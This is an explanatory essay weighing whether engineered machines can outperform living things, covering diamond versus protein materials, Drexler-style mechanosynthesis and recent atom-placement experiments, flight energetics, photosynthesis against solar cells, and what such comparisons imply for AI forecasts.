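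The step from a year to a few days therefore rests mainly on experience curves, which describe how costs fall as production grows. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people have built so far, and they extrapolate the fall in costs over that billionfold increase. Their most cautious assumption gives a doubling time of a few days, and their most aggressive one gives less than a second. The extrapolation evidently includes no physical limit on how fast robots can build things, since it can give a doubling time of less than a second, so it is also weak evidence for a doubling time of a few days.

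Biological growth rates would apply most directly to machines made of living tissue. Another reader suggested breeding large numbers of small, fast-growing creatures and merging them into bigger "biorobots" through something like insect metamorphosis. Such workers wouldn't depend on worldwide supply chains, and they might multiply as fast as flies. The reader wants them to build mines and ordinary factories, which would still take time and require metal and other materials that organisms don't make.

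## Why living material is weaker than diamond and whether stronger molecular machines can be built

Cells build themselves mostly from proteins, which form and break down easily in warm water but make soft flesh. A diamond blade cuts skin, although both contain a lot of carbon. Yudkowsky has long taken this as a sign that molecular machines made of stiffer material could far outperform living ones. Critics dispute his account of proteins and doubt that anyone could build such machines.

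### Strong and weak bonds

In a covalent bond, two atoms share electrons. Breaking a covalent bond between two carbon atoms takes about 350 kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol), or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bond. That is 135 times the thermal energy kT at body temperature, so random jostling almost never breaks the bond.

Much weaker attractions act between molecules, and between different parts of the same molecule. A hydrogen bond forms when a hydrogen atom with a slight positive charge attracts a negatively charged atom nearby. Breaking one takes roughly 10 kJ/mol, or 4 kT. Van der Waals attractions, which come from brief fluctuations in charge, take 0.4 to 4 kJ/mol to break, or at most about 1.6 kT. Thermal jostling constantly breaks bonds this weak.

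Covalent bonds link a protein's amino acids into a long chain, which folds because hydrogen bonds form between its parts and its oily parts cluster together away from the water. Some proteins also have a few covalent bonds between sulphur atoms that hold the fold in place. For a typical protein, the folded shape is more stable than the loose chain by only 20 to 60 kJ/mol in total, less than a fifth of the energy of one carbon–carbon bond. Boiling an egg therefore unfolds its proteins but leaves the chains intact. In diamond, every carbon atom is covalently bonded to four others, so cracking it requires breaking covalent bonds.

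### Strength and toughness

Bond energies alone don't determine how strong a material is. Tensile strength is the pulling force per unit area that breaks a sample. Toughness, measured here as the energy a cubic metre absorbs before breaking, also depends on how far the material stretches. The values below are typical, but samples vary widely.

| Material | Tensile strength (gigapascals) | Energy absorbed (megajoules per cubic metre) |
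|---|---|---|
| Wood, along the grain | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Bone | 0.15 | 4 |
| Structural steel | 0.4 | 100 |
| High-tensile steel | 1.5 | 6 |
| Spider dragline silk | 1.1 | 160 |
| Diamond film | 0.2–0.4 | less than 0.1 |
| Single carbon nanotube | 11–63 | 60–2,000 |

The figure for the strength of diamond film comes from *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a reply by bhauth, who blogs about chemistry and materials. The films were a quarter of a millimetre thick. The energies for diamond and nanotubes are calculated from σ²/2E, where σ is the strength and E the stiffness, because both materials stretch elastically until they snap.

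A flawless diamond could withstand about 90 gigapascals, over 200 times as much as the films. Real samples break sooner because stress concentrates at the tips of cracks. A crack of depth a lowers the strength to about

σ = K/√(πa),

where K measures the material's resistance to cracking, about 5 megapascals × √metre for diamond. The films' strength corresponds to flaws 50 to 150 micrometres deep, which is plausible in a film 250 micrometres thick. But a part only 30 nanometres thick can't contain a crack deeper than 30 nanometres, and by the same formula it would withstand about 16 gigapascals. The figures for film are therefore a good argument against diamond bridges and a weak one against diamond machinery a few nanometres across.

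Evolution has produced strong materials where strength mattered. As bhauth points out, spider silk lines up covalent chains along its length, and the load-bearing parts of wood can be stronger than steel for their weight. A single nanotube is still 10 to 60 times stronger than silk. Fibres spun from many nanotubes lose most of this advantage, because only weak forces stop the tubes from sliding past one another. One physicist in the discussion guessed that an ideal carbon composite that was both tough and strong would beat the best biological materials by less than a factor of ten.

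### Why evolution builds with weak folds

In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that proteins could evolve because weak forces hold their folds together. A mutation usually replaces one amino acid, and the protein often shifts shape slightly but still does much the same job, occasionally a little better. If strong bonds fixed the whole shape, a single change would less often produce a useful variant. Natural selection therefore worked with molecules whose folds are weakly held, but an engineer could start from stronger ones. Evolution sometimes found stronger bonds, as in bone, wood and fingernails, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider these special cases.

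This case gives the most specific support so far for step 3 of the argument from nature, because it includes both a better material and a reason evolution would not have produced it.

Over the years, Yudkowsky had often summarised the argument by claiming that proteins are held together by van der Waals forces, which he compared to static cling, rather than by covalent bonds. In 2023, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal objected that a protein's chain is covalent from end to end, and that hydrogen bonds usually matter more to its fold than van der Waals forces do. An organic chemist who checked the post broadly agreed, and added that load-bearing proteins such as collagen have covalent strands running their whole length.

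Yudkowsky replied that a structure is only as strong as its weakest link, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. He conceded that bone fits this argument badly, since its individual bonds are about as strong as diamond's and it is weaker mainly because of irregularities and fault lines.

The reply explains why flesh tears and why heat disables enzymes, but it leaves out that many weak bonds can share a load. About 35 hydrogen bonds together have the energy of one carbon–carbon bond. In Kevlar, neighbouring strands overlap over such long distances that a strand snaps before it slides out. The static-cling summary was wrong about proteins, but its underlying point about their folds is largely right.

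A more serious objection is that biological machines need weak bonds to work. An enzyme uses them to hold its substrate, change shape around it and release the product. A protein that has unfolded in the heat can often refold by itself, and a cell can break a damaged one down into amino acids and reuse them. A broken diamond part could not be repaired or recycled in these ways. Machines made of stiff materials would need other ways to assemble, move and recover from damage. But they might also work over a much wider range of temperatures and in liquids other than water, as a protein engineer in the same discussion expected.

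### Whether enzymes could make diamond

Yudkowsky saw no physical reason why enzymes couldn't make diamond, and suggested that evolution may have missed such enzymes because they would require several simultaneous changes. bhauth calls this "very wrong". Cells join carbon atoms with the help of neighbouring chemical groups, which stabilise the short-lived arrangements of atoms partway through the reaction. In diamond, a carbon atom already bonded to three others has to bond to a fourth. It then has no room for the temporary double bond that many such reactions use, so the reaction needs highly reactive fragments that an enzyme can hardly control. Bone mineral, by contrast, forms from ions that dissolve in water and that proteins can carry.

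A commenter with a background in biochemistry first thought that enzymes could make diamond, but then accepted the problem of the fourth carbon and concluded that any method would be very hard, though perhaps not impossible. If so, animals lack diamond bones because of the chemistry available to them, not because natural selection failed to produce something within easy reach. Bostrom and Sandberg class this kind of limit as an evolutionary restriction.

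The same chemistry also affects how anyone might build stronger machines. Yudkowsky and Soares propose starting with ribosomes, which would make proteins that make small tools, which would then work with stronger materials. Proteins could more easily begin with silica or bone mineral, which living things already make, than with diamond.

The two sides also disagree about how rare wheels are in living things and why. Yudkowsky and Soares count only three cases in which evolution invented a freely rotating wheel: ATP synthase and two kinds of flagellum, the rotating tail that some microbes swim with. They argue that wheels are rare because a wheel and a bearing would have to evolve at the same time. bhauth lists other proteins that rotate, such as the enzymes that unwind DNA, and thinks rotation is uncommon because proteins that move back and forth are smaller, easier to evolve and usually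 just as useful.

### Drexler's proposal

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced a wide public to the idea of machines that build with atomic precision, and he worked it out in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed mechanosynthesis, which means building a structure by moving atoms or small molecules to chosen places and bonding them there. In ordinary chemistry, molecules meet at random, and the chemist chooses conditions that favour the wanted reaction. In Drexler's design, a stiff arm presses a reactive fragment against one spot, so that it can react nowhere else. This happens in a vacuum inside a sealed casing, and belts carry the finished pieces to larger arms that join them.

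Drexler chose designs that were easy to analyse, such as computers made of sliding diamond rods, which in 1992 were simpler to model than electronics on the same scale. One of his designs, a planetary gear, has about 3,500 atoms, compared with more than 100,000 in a ribosome. *If Anyone Builds It* cites two later designs as signs that his estimates were cautious. *Nanosystems* sketched a robot arm that would have needed millions of atoms, but a later atom-by-atom design needed only 2,596. In 1996, Drexler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle designed a reversible computer that would release 10,000 times less heat per operation than the one in *Nanosystems*, although their analysis was less careful.

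Drexler's factories would copy themselves in about an hour, which is slower than *E. coli* reproduces in broth. Their advantage over biology would be what they could make. All of these designs exist only as calculations and computer models.

### An artificial red blood cell

In 1998 Robert Freitas, who writes on medical uses of nanotechnology, published one of the most detailed designs, an artificial red blood cell. It is a diamond sphere one micrometre across with tanks for oxygen, carbon dioxide and water. *Respirocytes* (Freitas, 2002) describes how it would work. Rotors in the surface have pockets that bind only one kind of molecule. As a rotor turns, each pocket carries its molecule inside, where a rod pushes it out into the tank. Running the rotor backwards empties the tank. Each rotor would have about 100,000 atoms and move a million molecules a second. Small engines powered by glucose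 from the blood would drive the rotors, and a simple computer would control them.

In the 1998 paper, Freitas calculated that the device would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as natural red cells of the same total volume. The later article's numbers suggest an even larger gain. A red cell has 270 million haemoglobin molecules, each of which carries four oxygen molecules and gives up about one to the tissues. A cell of about 90 cubic micrometres therefore delivers about 270 million oxygen molecules, or 3 million per cubic micrometre. The artificial cell holds 1.5 billion in half a cubic micrometre, or about 3 billion per cubic micrometre, which is a thousand times as many.

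The gain comes from pressure. Freitas assumes that diamond can safely bear a stress of 100,000 atmospheres, or 10 gigapascals, and fills the tanks to only 1,000 atmospheres, which he describes as a 100-fold safety margin. However, the stress in the wall of a hollow sphere is greater than the pressure inside it:

stress = pressure × radius / (2 × wall thickness).

The device has 18 billion structural atoms. If all of them went into the outer wall, the wall would be about 33 nanometres thick and under about 7,600 atmospheres of stress. The margin would then be about 13, not 100. That could still be enough, because a wall that thin can't contain large cracks.

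Freitas calculated that a litre of fluid, half of it devices, would let a resting person go without breathing for 3.8 hours. But nobody has built one of these devices, or even one of their diamond tanks or rotors. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that this design would fail somewhere, but argue that another could still work. Freitas's calculation supports them only on how much oxygen a given volume can hold, and only if someone can make flawless diamond walls.

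### The objections of Smalley and Jones

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering hollow carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that mechanosynthesis could not work as a general way of building things. He reasoned that a machine would have to control every atom near the site of a reaction, and that the many arms this required would not fit because they are made of atoms too. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom that bonds to an arm might not come off where the builder wants it.

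Drexler and his colleagues answered that their designs had no such fingers. They argued that a mechanical arm could bring reactive groups together without gripping every atom, as an enzyme or a ribosome does. When Drexler and Smalley debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley objected that enzymes and ribosomes need water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler replied that he had cited ribosomes only as evidence that reactions can be directed by positioning molecules, and that his factories would use no enzymes or water. Smalley doubted that reactions would go as intended without something like an enzyme to guide them.

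Smalley's argument about fingers addressed a machine that Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley's question about which reactions would work was fair, and Drexler could then answer it only with calculations.

Richard Jones, a British physicist, criticised the proposal on other grounds in Physics World (2004). He accepted that cells prove sophisticated molecular machines are possible, and didn't think Drexler's machines would break any law of physics. But he argued that familiar engineering fails at this scale. Thermal motion constantly bends and shakes small parts, which makes close tolerances hard to keep. Surfaces stick together, so sliding parts may seize up or create heavy friction. In water, passing molecules would also keep hitting the machine from outside. Living things make use of these conditions, since their molecules find one another by random motion and stick together in the right arrangement.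 Jones therefore recommended soft materials and biological designs, and judged Drexler's approach "the least likely to deliver results".

Drexler had addressed thermal motion in *Nanosystems* by making the parts stiff. The typical displacement of an arm of stiffness k_s is

√(kT/k_s).

At room temperature, thermal motion typically displaces an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by 0.02 nanometres, about a seventh of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. A displacement of 0.1 nanometres, which might be enough to cause a reaction in the wrong place, would occur about once in a million tries. An arm 100 times softer, closer to a flexible protein, would typically be off by 0.2 nanometres and would miss often. To reduce friction, Drexler proposed hard, smooth surfaces whose atoms don't line up, so that the forces on them nearly cancel. Experimenters have since measured very low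 friction between graphite layers arranged this way.

These replies make the machines more plausible once they exist, but they don't explain how to build the first one. Jones also claimed that billions of years of evolution have highly optimised life for the physics of this scale, which would make it very hard to beat. His claim is nearly true of ATP synthase, but kinesin wastes most of the energy from its fuel inside the motor.

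In 2006, a US National Academies committee reviewing the federal nanotechnology programme took neither side in the debate over molecular factories. It found that theorists could calculate what such factories might do, but nobody could reliably predict their error rates, speed or efficiency, or the best path to building them. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

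### What experimenters have built

Freitas and Merkle had by then started a collaboration to make diamond by mechanosynthesis and hoped to have commercial factories by 2030. Nearly all of the collaboration's work was theoretical. In one simulated tool, two germanium atoms held a pair of carbon atoms to place on a diamond surface. Pulling the tool away took less energy if the pair came with it than if the pair stayed on the surface, which was Smalley's sticky-finger problem. The placement failed in four out of five simulated attempts, but in a later, more detailed simulation it always worked.

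Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, began experiments for the collaboration in 2008. His team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface. They switched to silicon, which is much easier to clean and image, and flipped pairs of surface atoms back and forth by mechanical force.

The best results so far come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose papers list Freitas and Merkle among their many authors. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp needle over a surface and uses the current between them to locate the atoms. Researchers rarely know how the atoms at the needle's tip are arranged, so its chemistry is unpredictable. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a reversed setup, in which the probe ends in a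 flat silicon crystal and tall molecules of known structure stand on the surface below it. The molecules act as needles for imaging the probe and as tools for altering it. In 27 of 28 trials, a molecule pulled a single chosen hydrogen atom off the probe through mechanical motion alone, with no voltage applied.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, then added atoms instead of removing them, at 4 degrees above absolute zero:

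1. Voltage pulses remove two hydrogen atoms from the hydrogen-covered silicon, leaving two reactive sites.
2. A higher voltage removes a protective iodine atom from the tool molecule and exposes a pair of carbon atoms.
3. With the voltage off, the microscope brings the two sides together in steps of 50 picometres (a twentieth of a nanometre) until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
4. As the two sides separate, the bond between the carbon and the tool breaks, and the pair settles across both sites.

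This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The team placed nine carbon pairs in an X, and in other experiments added a second pair on top of the first to make chains of four carbon atoms, a structure nobody had reported before. The tool released the carbon even though the carbon's bonds to the tool and to the silicon are calculated to be almost equally strong, so the sticky fingers problem is manageable at least for this reaction.

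Success depends heavily on the surface and the tool. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) placed carbon on bare silicon without prepared sites in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, the tool tore out a silicon atom instead. They then designed a tool for removing silicon, mainly by replacing the germanium atom that holds the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which makes the pair's bond to the tool harder to break. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and in all 100 at 77 degrees above it. The team used it to cut patterns of about ten atoms and could sometimes pick up a stray atom, which is a first form of error correction.

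These experiments avoid most of the difficulties that Jones described because they take place in extreme cold and high vacuum and use a large microscope for positioning. Nobody has yet used mechanosynthesis to make a piece of diamond or a moving part. MIT (2026) announced a faster method, with which researchers there and at Oak Ridge National Laboratory can move tens of thousands of atoms within a material in minutes at room temperature, but it rearranges an existing material instead of building a new one. Oak Ridge has also developed an AI system that positions individual molecules, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). Such automation could replace some of the slow work at the microscope.

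### From physically possible to buildable

Building Drexler's 3,500-atom gear two atoms at a time would take 1,750 steps. A machine that couldn't correct errors would have to fail less than about once in 2,500 steps to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake. Cowie and colleagues' tool failed about once in 15. Freitas's artificial cell would take 9 billion steps, or 285 years at one step a second, and the microscope is much slower than that because it takes an image after each attempt. Nobody has yet built a small arm that could do this work, and a factory would need huge numbers of them working in parallel.

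*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI will become but rarely about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects molecular nanotechnology within a year or two after a large population of superhuman AI agents starts work. Whether that is realistic depends on the technology as well as the AI. Epoch AI recommends choosing one technology, specifying the number and abilities of the AI workers, and then estimating how long they would need to develop it. The group knows of only one public attempt at such an estimate, a study of solar power built by robots.

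*Nanosystems* is an example of exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out what future engineers could build. Epoch AI defends the method with two successes. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they existed. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes. Like Feynman's forecast, these predictions showed what was possible but not when it would happen. *Nanosystems* is 34 years old, and its central machine has not been built.

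Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to close this gap quickly because they think the problem is mostly intellectual and don't expect testing to take long. The experiments support them in part. Blue and colleagues predicted from bond energies that a carbon atom would make a better removal tool than germanium, and the carbon tool worked every time. But Moriarty's team couldn't tell from simulations of the early diamond tools how hard the surface itself would be to prepare and image. Better reasoning could reduce the number of experiments a project needs, and researchers with more microscopes could run them in parallel. The remaining time would depend on how many steps need the result of the previous one, and nobody has published a careful estimate of that for mechanosynthesis.

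## Birds and aircraft, leaves and solar cells

People have used aircraft and solar panels for decades, so they are easier to compare with living things than Drexler's factories are. Forecasters still disagree about whether engineers have beaten evolution at flying or collecting sunlight, mostly because the forecasters measure different things.

### Speed, load and range

An airliner cruises at about 900 kilometres an hour, eight times as fast as a swift in level flight. The largest cargo plane ever built, the Antonov An-225, once carried about 250 tonnes, while an eagle carries a few kilograms. Most of the difference in load comes from size. A harpy eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight, and Boeing's roomiest 747 freighter lifts almost its own empty weight in fuel and cargo.

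Birds come closer to matching aircraft in range. In 2022 a bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird, flew 13,560 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania without stopping, about as far as a passenger 747 can fly. In 2006 an aircraft designed for long range flew 41,000 kilometres without refuelling.

Someone who wants to show that birds outperform aircraft can choose a measure that favors birds. *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs*, a parody of articles about AI and employment, notes that birds flap their wings faster than any aircraft and that no plane could cope with the turbulence a hummingbird flies through. Flapping speed doesn't matter to passengers, but steadiness in rough air is a real ability that a comparison of top speeds would miss.

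### Energy used in flight

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with ten machines. It is part of a project on what comparing evolution with human engineering suggests about future AI. The table converts some of the paper's figures into the energy needed to move one kilogram one kilometre.

| Flyer | Kilojoules per kilogram-kilometre | Distance on one kilojoule |
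|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 2.8–15 | 350 km |
| Wandering albatross | 0.3–0.7 | 240 m |
| Wright Flyer | 16–45 | 13 cm |
| Gossamer Albatross (human-powered) | 2.2–5.3 | 3.3 m |
| Boeing 747-400 | 1.2–2.6 | 2 mm |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered) | 0.009 | 1.5 km |

On the same amount of energy, the butterfly flies about 170 million times as far as the 747, mainly because it weighs about half a gram. Adjusted for weight, the 747 is more efficient than the butterfly, and the albatross is 1.7 to 7.7 times as efficient as the 747.

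In 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr, an uncrewed plane with a 25-metre wingspan, to its comparison and mistakenly concluded that it was 50 times as energy-efficient as an albatross. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the 56,000 kilometres the plane flew in 26 days by the energy in a single battery charge. But the Zephyr recharges its batteries from the sun so that it can fly at night, as Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun* explains.

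Physics also rules out the figure of 0.009 kilojoules per kilogram-kilometre. Energy divided by distance is a force, and this figure corresponds to a thrust of about 1/1,100 of the plane's weight. The best gliders need about 1/70 of theirs. If the Zephyr emptied its batteries every night and used the same amount of energy by day, it needed about 0.5 kilojoules per kilogram-kilometre, about as much as the albatross.

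The albatross also gets much of its energy from the wind, which is not included in the table. In still air it would need a thrust of about a twentieth of its weight, and muscles turn only about a quarter of food energy into work. It would therefore use about 2 kilojoules of food energy per kilogram-kilometre, which is within the range for the 747.

A bird and a jumbo jet can come out so close because of how thrust depends on speed. Life Itself reproduces the physicist David MacKay's formula for the thrust a flyer needs at speed v:

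½cρAv² + ½(mg)²/(ρBv²).

Here m is the flyer's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, ρ the density of the air, c the drag coefficient, A the frontal area, and B the area of air that the wings push downwards. The first term is ordinary drag, which grows with speed. The second is the cost of staying up, which shrinks with speed. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, and it is then

mg√(cA/B).

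Neither speed nor air density appears in this result, so the least energy per kilogram-kilometre depends only on the flyer's shape and on how well its engine or muscles turn fuel into thrust. A heavier flyer has a higher best speed but need not use more energy per kilogram. The 747 can fly over ten times as fast as an albatross while using a similar amount of energy per kilogram-kilometre, and gliders show that a better shape could cut the thrust an albatross needs to about a third.

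### What forecasters inferred from the invention of aircraft

In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo criticised the common argument that human-level machines must be far off because the brain is complicated, efficient and poorly understood. He replied that evolution tends to produce complicated and efficient designs even where a crude one would do. A sceptic in 1900 could have made the same case against aircraft by pointing out that nobody understood how birds soar or steer, or how to make a machine that heals.

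Kokotajlo guessed that the main obstacle to powered flight had been the power-to-weight ratio of engines, and then had an assistant collect data on engines. The Wright brothers flew at about the time engines caught up with bird muscle on this measure. Kokotajlo suggested that computation might be the main obstacle in AI, so that once machines had as much of it as a brain, researchers might need only a few years to work out the rest.

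The figures from AI Impacts support one part of this argument. The Wright Flyer used about 50 times as much energy per kilogram-kilometre as an albatross, yet it flew, so flight did not require a bird's efficiency. The larger inference is weaker because, as Kokotajlo acknowledged, it rests on one invention. A commenter offered nuclear fusion as a counterexample. Physicists have long known that fusion powers the stars and that temperature and pressure are the main variables, but decades of effort have not produced a commercial fusion power station.

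### Running animals and robots

Animals run with more agility, range and robustness than robots do. To find out why, Samuel Burden and colleagues compared the power, frame, actuation, sensing and control subsystems of animals and robots in a 2024 review in *Science Robotics*. Yet they found that, with few exceptions, the engineered parts were as good as the biological ones or better, according to the abstract in Robophilosophy's *Why Animals Can (Still) Outrun Robots*.

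- **Power.** Petrol stores about as much energy per kilogram as body fat. Most running robots use batteries, which store about 40 times less, although electric motors waste less of it than muscles do.
- **Frame.** Carbon fibre is stiffer and stronger than bone for its weight.
- **Actuation.** *Characterization and Thermal Management of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator* (2020) found that actuators in a sample of mostly small robots delivered on average 340 per cent more power per kilogram than animals' muscles. But these are peak figures, which a motor can sustain only until it overheats.
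- **Sensing and control.** A signal crosses a robot's wiring in billionths of a second. The fastest nerves take about eight thousandths of a second to carry one a metre.

Burden and colleagues concluded that animals have the advantage over robots because their parts work better together. A leg muscle can act as a motor, a brake or a spring, and the tendon attached to it stores energy between steps. Natural selection acts on the whole animal, whereas engineers often build robots from motors and batteries developed for other purposes. CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals* (2024) reports that Kaushik Jayaram, a co-author, found the result "kind of upsetting" for an engineer.

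In September 2026, four-legged robots were still behind mammals in top speed. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) plots top speed against body mass for both and describes a "persistent performance gap", despite rapid progress in control software that learns. It finds that most robots' best performance rises roughly in line with the power of their motors, so the parts still matter. But it argues that stronger motors alone won't close the gap, and that designers should make more use of the way a body naturally swings.

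These comparisons cover only movement on legs. A car on a road easily outruns a cheetah, so whether machines outperform animals at moving over ground depends on whether wheeled vehicles count.

### Why animals have no wheels

Some molecular machines, such as ATP synthase, rotate freely, but no animal has a wheel on an axle. A large wheel would have to evolve together with its bearing, and its living tissue would be hard to supply. Tissue more than a few tenths of a millimetre from a blood vessel runs short of oxygen, but blood vessels and nerves that crossed a freely turning joint would twist until they tore. ATP synthase is small enough for random molecular motion to bring it everything it needs. An animal could perhaps grow a wheel from dead material, like that of a hoof, but it couldn't easily enlarge or repair the wheel afterwards.

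Wheels are also less useful without roads. To pull a wheel of radius r over a step of height h, an animal would need a horizontal force of

√(2rh − h²)/(r − h)

times the weight on the wheel. For a step a tenth as high as the radius, this is about half the weight. For a step half as high as the radius it is 1.7 times the weight, and at the full radius no horizontal force is enough. Small animals would suffer most, since a mouse on wheels two centimetres across would struggle with every five-millimetre pebble.

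On a smooth surface, a cyclist uses roughly a fifth to a third as much energy per kilometre as the same person walking. The muscles are the same, so the whole improvement comes from the bicycle, which evolution never produced, and the road, which people had to build. In Bostrom and Sandberg's terms, evolution's inability to produce such a machine is an evolutionary restriction, and the road is a changed trade-off.

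### From sunlight to fuel

The dispute about leaves began when Byrnes, in answer to Noosphere89's question about evolved designs, claimed that plants turn sunlight into chemical energy at least ten times less efficiently than the best human method. Cannell disagreed and gave figures for each stage in a leaf:

1. About 53 per cent of the energy in sunlight is at wavelengths that chlorophyll can use.
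2. The leaf's chlorophyll captures about 70 per cent of that. The rest bounces off, passes through or strikes something else.
3. Chlorophyll keeps about 76 per cent of what it captures, because it gets no more use out of a blue photon than a red one and releases the extra energy as heat.
4. About 32 per cent of the remaining energy ends up in sugar.
5. The plant uses some of the sugar to live and grow, which leaves 3 to 6 per cent of the original sunlight for a farmer to harvest.

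The first three stages give

0.53 × 0.70 × 0.76 ≈ 28 per cent,

and the fourth brings this down to about 9 per cent. Cannell took the 28 per cent to be the energy stored in ATP and NADPH, the molecules that power the making of sugar, and judged plants to be roughly level with solar cells.

The first three stages cover only losses that occur before any chemistry, so that reading is too generous. A plant needs at least eight photons to fix one molecule of carbon dioxide. For each mole of carbon dioxide, eight moles of red photons carry about 1,370 kilojoules, and the two moles of NADPH and three of ATP that they produce hold about 590, or 43 per cent. So only about 12 per cent of the energy in sunlight reaches ATP and NADPH.

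Byrnes compared the harvest with a 39 per cent efficient solar cell powering equipment that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen at 95 per cent efficiency. Together they would store 37 per cent of the sunlight's energy as hydrogen, nearly nine times the 4.3 per cent often quoted as the peak for crops. The figure for the cell is realistic, since the record in ordinary sunlight was 39.5 per cent in 2022, and a cell under light concentrated several hundred times has reached 47.6 per cent. But 95 per cent is very optimistic for splitting water. In 2016 a Stanford team measured a complete system at 30 per cent, also under concentrated light. An ordinary panel at 22 per cent and commercial equipment at 70 per cent would together store about 15 per cent of the sunlight's energy.

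Robert Blankenship and colleagues addressed the same problem in *Science* in 2011. They argued that electricity, which nobody has yet stored, is not comparable with plant matter, and chose hydrogen from solar power as the fairer counterpart. The engineered system was clearly ahead over a whole year, but plants in the best conditions came within a factor of two or three of it for short periods. Comparing matching stages gives a similar result:

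| Stage | Plant | Engineered system |
|---|---|---|
| First usable form of energy | 12% (ATP and NADPH) | 22% for an ordinary panel, 39.5% for the best cell in ordinary sunlight |
| Stored fuel | 9% (sugar) | 15% with ordinary equipment, 30% in the laboratory (hydrogen) |
| Whole year | about 1% for typical crops | about 10% |

Plants meet Cannell's standard of a factor of ten at each stage, but not over a year. Byrnes's factor of about ten is right for a year's harvest, but it counts the energy the plant uses for its own upkeep and growth and leaves out the energy needed to make the panel. Hydrogen is also a less convenient fuel than sugar. By one estimate, turning electricity into a carbon-based fuel is about 40 per cent efficient, which would reduce an ordinary panel's overall efficiency to 9 per cent, the same as a leaf's efficiency in making sugar.

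Some of the leaf's losses look avoidable. Photosynthesis uses two light-driven steps in series, and both absorb the same visible colours. Engineers stack solar-cell layers that absorb different colours, and Blankenship and colleagues suggested redesigning one of the plant's steps to use infrared light. Leaves in full sun also absorb far more light than they can use and may have to release up to 80 per cent of it as heat, partly because the enzyme rubisco is slow. A leaf that absorbs too much light still benefits by shading its neighbours. A farmer would prefer each leaf to absorb less and let the rest through, which is an example of what Bostrom and Sandberg call value discordance.

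### Growth, repair and supplies

Engineers can use materials and methods that would kill any organism. The silicon in a solar cell crystallises from a melt at 1,414 degrees Celsius, and the gas in a jet engine is even hotter. An aircraft also doesn't have to work until it is finished, whereas an albatross has to stay alive from the egg onwards and make every part of its body from what it can digest and carry in its blood.

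Unlike an aircraft, an albatross builds and maintains itself. It grows from an egg into a flying bird in less than a year, catches its own food and replaces worn feathers. Leaves also repair themselves, and in strong light they replace one of the main proteins of photosynthesis about every half hour. A solar panel can't repair itself, but it loses only about half a per cent of its output a year and lasts for decades.

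The comparison between the resources needed to build solar panels and leaves also depends on the measure. Panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated 4,000 days for solar power, compared with half a day for the fastest water plants to double. His solar figure is higher because he converted the price of a solar plant into energy at the price of electricity, which also counts wages and profits. A rooftop panel weighs hundreds of times as much per square metre as the dry matter of a rice leaf, mostly because of its glass and frame. By the figures that AI Impacts quotes, the Zephyr's cells weigh about 230 grams per square metre, roughly five to ten times as much as the leaf's dry matter.

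Whether these abilities matter depends on the forecast. A forecast of self-copying factories has to account for growth, repair and supplies, and living things are far ahead of machines in all three. Someone estimating how fast a machine can fly, or how much it can do with a power station and a supply chain, can leave them out.

### A general rule for evolution against engineering

Christiano made these estimates to look for a rule that would apply to AI. A short document compared evolved and engineered versions of about ten things, including hearts, eyes and solar collectors, and concluded that artificial ones typically need 100 to 1,000 times more energy or mass for the same performance. Ajeya Cotra used the comparison in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. The report estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's.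 According to *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, Cotra assumed that such an AI would need ten times as much computing power to run as the brain does, because engineers usually do worse than evolution. The report's median date for such an AI was 2052.

The evidence for the rule is weak. Christiano's estimates range from ten times better than nature, for the efficiency of solar power, to 10,000 times worse, for the time solar power takes to repay its cost. Some are also rough guesses. Christiano estimated that a dialysis machine uses over 300 times as much power as the kidneys, assuming that kidneys use energy in proportion to their weight, or about half a watt. But kidneys are unusually active and use about 6 watts, so the machine uses less than 30 times as much.

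Alexander pointed out that such gaps change over time, since solar power was several orders of magnitude worse a few decades ago. In 2026 a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, raised a related objection, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Schneider-Joseph argued that most of these comparisons would have had nearly the same result 20 years earlier or later, so one could infer little from them about how good machine learning was in 2020.

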